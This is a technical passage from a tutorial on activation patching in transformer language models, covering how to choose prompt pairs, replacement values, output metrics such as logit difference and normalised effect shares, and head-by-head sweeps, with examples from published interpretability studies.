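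Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of prompt pair affects which heads are detected. They denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary" and used the logit difference as the outcome, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads. Missing the Duplicate Token Heads is unsurprising if those heads mainly signal that a name is repeated, because both prompts repeat a name. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, almost every variant of their method detected all three Name Mover Heads. They recommend trying several prompt pairs on the same task.

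A more drastic change also affects the measurement. Under the three-name replacement, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.0005, so its raw probability can hardly fall further. The distance between the prompts also affects how much PIE and TIE differ.

### Separating a rule from a token

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two contrasts to separate heads that carry an abstract rule from heads that carry a particular token. The model sees two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third. In the ABA pattern the last token repeats the first, and in the ABB pattern it repeats the second. The tokens are random fragments, so the model can't rely on familiar associations between them. These are the prompts from one of their illustrations, without the "^" that follows each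 item as a separator:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Rule changed (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Token changed (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

Yang and colleagues run the model on the base prompt and patch in a head's output from one of the other two prompts. The rule-changed prompt has the same right answer as the base prompt, "ks", so patching in a head that carries the answer token should have no effect. But if the head carries the rule, the model should now apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The token-changed prompt has the same rule as the base prompt, so a head that carries the rule should have no effect, while a head that carries the answer token should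 move the model towards "ixe".

In both cases, the score has the form of a PIE and is the increase in the logit of "ixe" minus the logit of "ks". In the rule contrast, "ks" is right on both prompts, so changing the whole prompt may barely move this logit difference. The total effect can therefore be close to zero even when single heads have large effects, and dividing a head's score by the total effect would then be meaningless.

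The main experiment used Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads and completes 95% of these patterns correctly after two examples. Yang and colleagues averaged over 200 prompts, half of them patching from ABB to ABA and half the other way. They first patched whole layers at every position, then single heads at the positions where they had predicted an effect. Three groups of heads emerged:

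| Heads | Contrast | Patched position | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | rule | third item of each example | early |
| Symbolic induction | rule | final separator | middle |
| Retrieval | token | final separator | late |

In their account, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into the abstract roles A and B, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the token that fills it. The colour scales of their heat maps run to about 0.5 logits for the first group, 1 for the second and 1.2 for the third. A shift of 1.2 logits multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 3.3, so one head moves the prediction but usually doesn't reverse it.

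Other evidence supports the interpretation. The symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item to whichever earlier item matches it. A simple classifier trained on their outputs told the roles A and B apart with 98.6% accuracy on tokens it had never seen, and one trained on the outputs of the symbolic induction heads reached 98.1%. But the outputs of both groups also retain some information about the specific tokens, so they are not purely abstract.

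Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, this time with ten examples. All but the four GPT-2 models solved the task almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Raw scores varied widely between models. The scale for symbolic induction heads reaches about 8 logits in Gemma-2 2B, which has 208 heads, but about 1.2 in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120.

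The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks, letter-string analogies and verbal analogies. In the verbal task, where the model completes pairs of synonyms or antonyms, the symbolic induction scores depended strongly on the direction of patching. Across heads, the scores from patching synonym prompts into antonym prompts had a correlation of −0.63 with those from the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues had averaged the two directions for the ABA and ABB patterns, but they reported them separately for the verbal task because averaging would have hidden this difference.

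### Two follow-ups from late 2026

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, from September 2026, applied the same contrasts to Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B while varying the number of examples. Gemma completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example and 99% with ten. But all three kinds of head are detectable with one example, and mostly the same heads rank highest as the number of examples changes. Their effects grow with more examples. The score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head rises from 1.4 with one example to 9.0 with ten.

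The study then patched these heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into prompts with fewer examples. In Gemma, this raised ABA accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example and from 1% to 56% with no examples, where symbol abstraction heads have no third items to act on. Patching the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did not help. The paper suggests that the remaining gap between 88% and 99% comes from heads that support both rules. Contrasting the rules can't reveal these heads, for the same reason that contrasting Mary and John can't reveal a head that promotes all names.

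The study also tested whether symbolic induction heads carry the rule independently of the tokens, by patching in their outputs from prompts with the same rule but entirely different tokens. In Llama, with one example in the target prompt, this raised ABA accuracy from 60% to 83%, exactly as much as patching from a prompt with matching tokens. In Gemma it gave about 69% of the improvement from matching tokens, and in Qwen about 52%. So the rule contrast seems to have selected heads that carry almost only rule information in Llama, but both rule and token information in Gemma and Qwen.

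In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch on a shorter version of the task. Patching revealed three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but the models had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the residual stream at the final position until the right token could be read off. The three-stage arrangement is therefore a finding about the pretrained models, not an artifact of the contrasts that would appear in any model that solves the task.

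Li and Webb also found that the training data mattered more than the architecture. They changed the residual stream at the third item by the average difference between the two rules and counted how often the answer flipped to the other rule's answer. It almost never flipped in models trained with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens when they first reached 95% accuracy. With 500 or more tokens, it almost always did. Even a plain feed-forward network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%.

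### What to put in place of the head output

With a matched prompt pair, the replacement value can be the same head's output on the other prompt. Researchers also use zero, the head's average output over a dataset, or its output on a randomly chosen prompt. The choice of value changes which effect the experiment measures.

Suppose a head adds three amounts to the logit of "Mary": 2.0 on every prompt, +0.6 or −0.6 depending on the wording of the sentence, and +0.9 or −0.9 depending on whether Mary or John is the recipient. On the clean prompt both variable amounts are positive, so the head contributes 3.5. The two wordings are equally common in the dataset, as are the two recipients, and wording is independent of recipient. Assume also that the patch doesn't change what the rest of the model contributes to the logit.

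| Replacement value | Contribution after patching | Loss from patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.5 |
| Dataset mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Random prompt | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0 to 3.0, average 1.5 |
| Matched counterfactual | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Only the matched counterfactual isolates the effect of the recipient, which is 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8. Replacement with zero also removes the constant 2.0, which is unrelated to who receives the drink. Replacement with the mean keeps the constant, but mixes the effect of the wording with half the effect of the recipient. Replacement with the value from a random prompt gives the same result as the mean on average, but individual results vary widely. In a real model, even the averages would differ because later layers respond nonlinearly.

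Zeroing is still useful for testing whether the model needs a head for anything at all. The September study built one vector per rule from the average outputs of 29 important heads in Gemma, multiplied it by 25 and added it to the residual stream on prompts without examples. This raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, but accuracy was only 13% with the retrieval heads zeroed. Zeroing the symbolic induction heads instead left accuracy at 65% on ABA and had no effect on ABB, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. It doesn't rule out that the retrieval heads also contribute a constant that later layers need.

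When the replacement value is a mean, the choice of dataset matters. Li and Webb computed one mean for each of the two rules, averaging over prompts with that rule. They used each pair of tokens in both orders, so that differences between tokens cancelled and the difference between the means reflected the rule. A mean over unrelated text would have removed everything specific to the task.

### Gaussian noise and its replacement

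Early experiments often used random noise instead of a second prompt. Researchers usually add the noise to the embeddings of the key words, not to the head output. The noised run then serves as the counterfactual, and they patch clean outputs into it. This is convenient because it works with any prompt and doesn't require a matching one.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the embeddings of the key words with replacing those words by similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five adjacent feed-forward layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence of where the model recalls facts. The peak was much weaker with word replacement. When they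 varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

The two methods also gave different results for heads. On 500 sentences of the Mary and John type, noise made a normally helpful Duplicate Token Head, 0.10, appear to hurt the model's performance. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" redirects the attention of the Name Mover Heads to the other name. Adding noise instead splits their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the right one, less than half the usual amount, and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally direct the Name Movers. This recovered the full logit difference after word replacement but only about half of it after noise, apparently because the noise had also disrupted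 other inputs to the Name Movers.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in a larger model, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. They recommend word replacement, and noise only when no suitable second prompt exists. Yang and colleagues chose the second prompt so that the answer token stays the same and only its role changes. Researchers have more recently questioned whether using two ordinary prompts is enough to keep the patched run ordinary.

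### States the model would not reach by itself

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric argument to show why combining parts of two natural states can produce one outside the natural range. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a vector at the right edge and the second from a vector at the top gives a vector about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain such combinations.

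If two heads' outputs normally vary together, patching only one of them produces a pair of outputs that may never occur otherwise. Replacing a single coordinate causes a similar problem, although patching a head replaces one term of a sum.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move vectors from their natural distribution: adding an average difference between two conditions, reconstructing a vector with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks it into separate features), and replacing selected directions using distributed alignment search. All three moved the vectors further than natural samples differ from one another. None of these interventions swaps a whole head output, so the divergence in ordinary head patching has to be measured separately.

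Divergence does not change the result if later layers are unaffected by the direction in which a patched vector is unusual. It can mislead when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate only the first two units, and those of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network assign both class B inputs to class A, which seems to confirm that this difference represents the class. However, the network assigns one of the two inputs to class A only because the patch activates the third unit, which no natural input activates.

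In another of their examples, which carries over easily to attention heads, an output depends on the difference between two components that are equal on every natural input. The two cancel, so neither affects the output in ordinary use. If a researcher replaces just one with its value from another prompt, they no longer cancel and the output may change sign. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

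Their proposed remedy is to add an extra training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, to distributed alignment search, which learns which directions of a vector to replace. The loss penalises patched vectors for differing, in both distance and angle, from the average of natural vectors that already have the intended combination of properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of this loss reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. On synthetic data, training on the loss alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions learned this way also transferred better to classes that were absent from training.

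The remedy does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence does not guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. It also needs something to train, whereas replacing a whole head output involves no learned choice of directions. Their other suggestions are more useful for head patching. Researchers can report how far patched states are from natural ones, check whether an effect holds across contexts, and move the patched vector to the nearest region of natural vectors to see if the effect remains. In the three-unit network, the change of class disappeared under this last check.

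Large multipliers are especially suspect. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that scale features by a factor of up to 15, and the September study scaled its rule vector by 25. At a multiplier of 100, ABA accuracy fell back from 86% to about 22%.

### Lining up tokens and choosing positions

Patching at a position makes sense only if that position has the same role in both prompts. A replacement name that splits into two tokens shifts everything after it by one place, so the researcher may insert an output computed at "gave" into the position of "a". To prevent this, the September study used only words that each model encodes as a single token and that don't merge with the separator. It also allowed for the extra start token that some models add and checked the length of every prompt. As a result, an example always takes up six tokens and the unfinished pattern four.

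Prompts of different lengths can work if the researcher matches token positions by their role in the prompt instead of by their number. The study's ten-example prompts are 54 tokens longer than its one-example prompts, but both end in a separator, where the model has to predict the answer. The study copied head outputs from one final separator to the other.

Yang and colleagues' rule contrast shows why the choice of position matters even when prompts are perfectly aligned. They patched at the third item of each example and at the final separator. Both prompts have the same token at each of these positions, so any difference in head output there must come from the context. Li and Webb's prompts have no separators, so the last position holds the second token of the unfinished pattern, which differs between the prompts. They found an effect at that position but noted that it might reflect the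 token rather than the rule.

Patching a head at all positions at once, as Zhang and Nanda did, avoids having to predict where it acts, but it gives a single number for everything the head does in the sentence. This can hide large differences between positions. Yang and colleagues compared their head scores with a related measure of how much a head contributes to in-context learning. When taken at the final position, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with their symbolic induction scores and 0.06 with their symbol abstraction scores. At the third items, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.47. A reasonable compromise is to sweep over layers and positions, then patch single heads where the effects are concentrated.

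### Filtering for correct answers

Researchers commonly keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, because otherwise the behaviour they want to explain is absent. Yang and colleagues did this for their analogy tasks. The September study considered two filters. The stricter requires the model to give the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 on both prompts of a pair, while the looser requires only that the right answer be the most probable token. With fewer than four examples, Gemma and Qwen rarely passed the strict filter even on prompts they answered correctly, so the study used the looser one throughout.

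Keeping only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly can discard most of the data. After one example, Gemma answers 17% of ABA prompts and 57% of ABB prompts correctly, so only about one pair in ten would remain if success on the two were independent. On the letter-string task, one condition had no valid pairs with one example and only four with two.

The prompts that pass the filter are also not a random sample. A head that helps produce the right answer affects which prompts pass, so the filter favours prompts on which the head's output was strong or the rest of the model responded strongly to it. Yang and colleagues found signs of such a difference between correct and incorrect trials. The similarity between head outputs matched the abstract roles better on correct trials, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.49 on incorrect trials for symbolic induction heads, and 0.52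 against 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads.

The September study found that the heads are already active after one example, but its scores come from the minority of prompts on which the model succeeded. They may therefore overstate the heads' effects on a typical one-example prompt. If so, the effects grow even more between one example and ten than the study reported. The accuracy experiments don't have this problem, because their target prompts include the ones the model gets wrong. A researcher can measure a filter's influence directly by reporting the average effect with and without it, along with the number of pairs in each average.

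## Measuring the change in log-probability

After choosing the prompts and the replacement value, the researcher has to choose which quantity to measure in the model's output. This choice can change a head's apparent importance by a large factor and can hide heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Two ways to raise a log-probability

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of the softmax normaliser, Σ exp(z), so the change Δ that a patch produces has two parts:

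Δ log P(Mary) = Δz(Mary) − Δ log Σ exp(z)

A patch can raise the log-probability of "Mary" by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.4 and all other tokens combined 0.1. A patch that lowers the logit of "John" by 2 and changes no other logit raises the probability of "Mary" to 0.76 and its log-probability by 0.42.

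Because the normaliser cancels, the logit difference in the example rises by 2, the amount by which the patch lowered the logit of "John". The difference also doesn't change when both names' logits rise equally. If names together have 20% of the probability and a head adds 1 to the logit of every name, each name's log-probability rises by 0.70, but the difference between any two stays the same. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, because a head that promotes names in general doesn't help to choose between Mary and John. It is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know why the model writes a name at all.

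### From "nurse" to "man"

The example from Vig and colleagues, in which "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that", shows how the measures differ on real numbers:

| Next word | After "nurse" | After "man" | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 3.1% | 31.5% | +28.4 points | +2.32 |
| she | 22.4% | 2.4% | −20.0 points | −2.23 |

The edit changes the log-probabilities of the two words by similar amounts in opposite directions. "He" rises by 2.32, which makes it about ten times as likely, and "she" falls by 2.23, which makes it about nine times less likely. The logit difference, "he" minus "she", rises by 2.32 + 2.23 = 4.55, which multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by about 95. The logit difference would rise by the same amount if the probability of "he" had not changed and "she" had become 95 times less likely. It also doesn't measure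 the pronouns' combined probability, which rose from 25.5% to 33.9%.

Vig and colleagues report the factor by which the odds change, minus one. The percentages give about 93.8, but the paper has 92.6 because it rounds before dividing. The 93.8 is about exp(4.55) − 1, so it contains the same information as the 4.55, but on an exponential scale. A head that raises the logit difference by 0.91, a fifth of the total, has an effect of 1.5 on this scale, less than 2% of 93.8. The interaction between a head and the rest of the model also depends on the scale.

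The stretching also affects averages. If the logit difference rises by 2 on one prompt and by 6 on another, the average rise is 4. The ratio effects are 6.4 and 402, which average 204, almost all of it from the second prompt. On sentences about professions, Vig and colleagues found an average total effect of 112 in GPT-2 small, with 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Such averages may reflect a few extreme sentences more than typical ones.

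Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures and found broadly the same pattern across heads, but the effect sizes depended much more on the measure. On Winobias, a set of sentences that test which occupation a model links to a pronoun, the total effect is nine times as large in the largest GPT-2 as in the smallest when measured by a ratio, about four times as large when measured by a log-ratio, and only 27% larger when measured by the change in the two options' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one.

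Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made a similar check in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They patched whole attention and feed-forward blocks in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J while it answered arithmetic questions. Their main measure averages the relative changes in the probabilities of two candidate results. Their alternative adds the increase in one result's log-probability to the decrease in the other's, which equals the change in the logit difference. Both measures identified the same places in the model. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for finding the largest effects, though it may matter a great deal when comparing their sizes.

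### Where the model starts

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Calculating three cases shows why:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | +0.6 points | +1.99 |
| 27% | 73% | +46 points | +1.00 |
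| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points | +0.01 |

In all three cases, the logit difference between this token and any other rises by 2. Log-probability rises by almost as much when the token is unlikely, but hardly changes when the token is already nearly certain. Raw probability hardly changes in either of those cases and is very sensitive in between, so a head looks important if it happens to act when the token's probability is intermediate.

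Rank and accuracy change even more abruptly. Accuracy doesn't change when a head supplies half the increase in logit difference needed to make "Mary" the top answer, so the whole effect is attributed to a head that supplies the last small part. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, the rank of the right answer changes only around layer 15. The probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

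Some researchers consider logits a more natural unit than probabilities because every component adds its output to the residual stream. If a head always writes +1 in favour of "Mary", it raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on all the other components.

### Heads that lower the right answer

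GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against the Name Movers by lowering the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda tested whether denoising would reveal these Negative Name Movers. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected both heads with logit difference but only 10.7 with raw probability. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if patching it lowered the average by at least 0.027, and patching 11.10 lowered it by 0.022.

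With three unrelated names, the original answer's probability starts even closer to zero, and raw probability failed to reveal either head, while the logit difference again revealed both. This problem occurs only when denoising from a low starting probability. In a noising experiment, the model usually gives the right answer a substantial probability, which leaves room for it to rise when the patch removes a harmful head's contribution.

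Measuring raw probability also changed where effects appeared. Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers at every token of the prompt in their factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had suggested that the model recalls a fact at the last token of the subject's name, and this hypothesis looks much stronger under probability than under logit difference. With word replacement, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the name's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

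Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can rise when a patch simply damages the model. On the counterfactual prompt, the model often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that pushes the output towards a uniform distribution will lower that probability and raise the logit difference. Checking the two log-probabilities separately helps to detect this. If the log-probability of "John" has fallen sharply and that of "Mary" has barely risen, the patch may not have restored anything.

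### The whole distribution and sets of answers

Some experiments compare complete next-token distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from the clean distribution P is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda measure how much closer the patch brings the model to the clean distribution, by subtracting the divergence after patching from the divergence before.

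This is useful for testing a circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs the task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's. For example, a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may appear better than the model. KL divergence penalises departures from the model in both directions, but it also counts changes unrelated to Mary or John, and it doesn't show which token gained probability.

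Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran into numerical problems with it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses it for attention heads and separately measures how much of the margin between answers the patch recovers.

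Other tasks have several right answers. If a sentence gives the year a war began and the model has to complete the year it ended, any later year is correct. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains that the logit difference does not extend well to such cases, because logits have no fixed zero point. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, but it changes the difference between two sums of logits if one set has more tokens than the other. The paper instead sums the probabilities of the right answers and subtracts those of the wrong ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same measure for years, prices and verb forms. This measure has the same problems near 0 and 1 as raw probability. Taking the logarithm of each sum before subtracting avoids most of them, and the normaliser still cancels.

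### Shares of the total effect

Researchers often divide a head's effect by the total effect. For denoising, the normalised score is

share restored = PIE / TE

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean outcome. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference this way. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) normalise the log-probability of the correct word in the same way when they patch part of the residual stream. To select attention heads, they use the change in log-probability without normalising it.

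Dividing by the total effect removes the units but not the dependence on scale. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, patch heads from a run on an image into a run on the same image with an object removed. They measure the share of the gap in perplexity that each head closes. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% without the object and 50% with it, and patching a head raises it from 1% to 2%:

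| Scale | Without object | After patching | With object | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −3.91 | −0.69 | 18% |
| Perplexity | 100 | 50 | 2 | 51% |

All three shares are correct, so a claim that one head mediates half the effect means little without the scale.

A share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is not a true proportion. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found negative shares for many heads. Shares above 1 arise when some components offset the effect of others. If helpful heads contribute +5 to the logit difference and harmful ones −2, the total effect is 3, and patching only the helpful heads restores 5/3 of it, or 167%.

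The score becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found single prompts on which a circuit for the Mary and John task recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. Wu and colleagues found that a circuit's normalised error tends to be larger where the model's own behaviour is weaker, and concluded that extreme scores on single prompts come mostly from the definition of the score and not from bad circuits.

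Dividing by a negative total effect gives a positive score to a patch that makes the model more wrong. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies the Mary and John task to a model that isn't a transformer, therefore divides by the absolute value. It also replaces a total effect of exactly zero with 1. The replacement prevents division by zero, but dividing by a total effect of 0.01 still multiplies every patch's effect by 100.

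*Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score for single prompts that stays between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the circuit's relative distance from the full model, with negative results set to zero, so restoring 90% and restoring 110% both give 0.9. This suits circuits that should match the model. It would be a poor choice for single heads, because every harmful head would score zero, the same as a head that does nothing.

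### Averaging before dividing

Unstable shares on single prompts also distort averages. Here is an invented head on three prompts:

| Prompt | PIE | Total effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500% |

The average of the shares is 183%. Dividing the average PIE by the average total effect gives 2.5/8.1, or 31%. The second calculation weights each prompt's share by its total effect, so the third prompt, where there was almost nothing to restore, hardly counts. Miller and colleagues found that the two calculations give different scores for the same circuit.

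*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, averages the per-prompt shares and adds connections to a circuit until the average is between 99% and 101%. A circuit that restores 0% on half the prompts and 200% on the other half would meet this criterion, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a close match on individual prompts.

### Which outcome to use

When the prompts contrast two answers, the change in the logit difference is the best main outcome, with the change in each answer's log-probability reported beside it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes almost no extra computation once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. If the right answer has no natural alternative to compare it with, the next best choice is its log-probability, reported with the starting value so that readers can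 see whether it could have changed much. For a set of right answers, the log of their summed probability can replace a single log-probability. A divergence is appropriate when any change in the output matters, and accuracy is appropriate when the question is whether a whole group of heads reproduces the behaviour.

Researchers should report PIE, TIE and the total effect in their original units, averaged over prompts. If the share of the total effect that is mediated is also useful, they should divide the average indirect effect by the average total effect, and omit the share when the average total effect is close to zero.

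## Measuring every head in a model

A sweep repeats the same patch for every head and records a PIE and a TIE for each. Two of the four runs involve no patch and are the same for all heads, so nearly all the computation comes from repeating the other two for each head.

### The sweep step by step

The researcher first picks the token position to patch, such as the final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John. Then:

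1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store the outcome Y(a) and every head's output at the chosen position.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the same things.
3. Pick a head. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt again, and when the computation reaches that head's layer, overwrite the head's output with its stored clean value. Leave the other heads in the layer alone and let the rest of the model run as usual.
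4. Subtract Y(a') from the new outcome. This is the head's PIE on this pair.
5. Run the model on the clean prompt with the head's stored counterfactual value, and subtract the new outcome from Y(a). This is its TIE.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every head, then the whole procedure for every prompt pair.
7. Average each head's PIE and TIE over the pairs, and keep the values for single pairs as well.

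A patched run doesn't have to repeat the whole forward pass. A patch in layer 20 can't change anything in earlier layers, so the code can restart from the stored residual stream at layer 20. A patch at the last position can't change earlier positions either, so the model can reuse their stored keys and values and process only the last token. This removes most of the computation on a long prompt.

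Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, ran a sweep of this kind to find the heads that carry a subject's grammatical number to the verb. A typical pair of prompts is "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and the outcome is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". They tested every head at the last position over 400 pairs, in Pythia-1b (16 layers of 8 heads) and in ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. They tested each head twice, first replacing its output with its output from the other prompt, then replacing it with its average output.

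They call the first score, which comes from a single run, "sufficiency", although either prompt could count as clean because both elicit agreement. The score is a normalised TIE if the singular prompt is clean and a normalised PIE if the plural one is.

Yao and colleagues also repeated the sweep at different stages of training. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, but two heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head controlled it later. The results of a sweep therefore apply only to the weights tested, even if later versions of the model behave similarly.

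### Where to overwrite the head

In GPT-2 small, the stacked vector that enters a layer's output matrix has 768 numbers, 64 for each of the 12 heads. Head 3 occupies numbers 192 to 255, counting both heads and numbers from zero. The matrix's output vector also has 768 numbers, but each is a sum of contributions from all 12 heads, so no block of 64 belongs to a single head. Code that cuts the output vector into 12 blocks of 64 still runs without an error.

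A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, and its output matrix returns their sum and their difference:

| Run | Head 1 | Head 2 | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 | (4, 2) |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Clean, head 1 overwritten | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| Clean, first block of the output overwritten | 2 | 0 | (2, 2) |

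The last row gives the head values that would produce the output (2, 2). Overwriting the block moved head 1 only halfway and also changed head 2, which has the same value on both prompts.

The safe place to intervene is therefore before the output matrix. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do all their head patching there. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets heads to zero at the same point, which leaves their queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. To intervene after the output matrix, a researcher has to multiply each head's slice by its own part of the matrix, then add the difference between the two prompts' results to the layer's output.

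In models with grouped-query attention, the number of heads depends on what one counts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* lists both numbers for its three models:

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 |

A sweep over head outputs measures each query head, so in Llama 3.1-8B it covers 1,024 heads rather than the 256 key-value heads. The study used TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, which gives each query head its own copy of the key and value matrices so that head numbering is consistent across models.

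### An early sweep over attention weights

Vig and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 to find those that link pronouns to stereotyped occupations. They used prompts from Winobias, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", instead of the nurse sentence from their neuron experiments. The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and, for each head, replaced the attention weights in the original run with those from the run with the edited prompt.

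Replacing only the attention weights changes which words the head attends to but not their value vectors. The difference is small in this design because the edited word, a pronoun, comes last, so all the earlier words have the same value vectors in both prompts. If the edited word came earlier, replacing only the weights would miss any change in the value vectors of that word and the words after it.

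A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest, a pattern that did not appear in a model with random weights. Vig and colleagues then built a set of heads by adding, at each step, the one that raised the joint effect most. In GPT-2 small, 10 heads matched the effect of replacing the weights of all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so a set that leaves them out can match the total with few heads.

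The sum of the single-head effects was close to the effect of changing all the heads at once, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model. However, the prompts were not a neutral sample, because Vig and colleagues dropped those with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 prompts and roughly doubled the average total effect, from 0.12 to 0.25.

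Later researchers kept the sweep but generally patched the head's output instead. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason for including outputs. Patching the query has no effect if the two prompts produce the same query vector, even though the head may matter through its keys or values.

### Heads that carry a task

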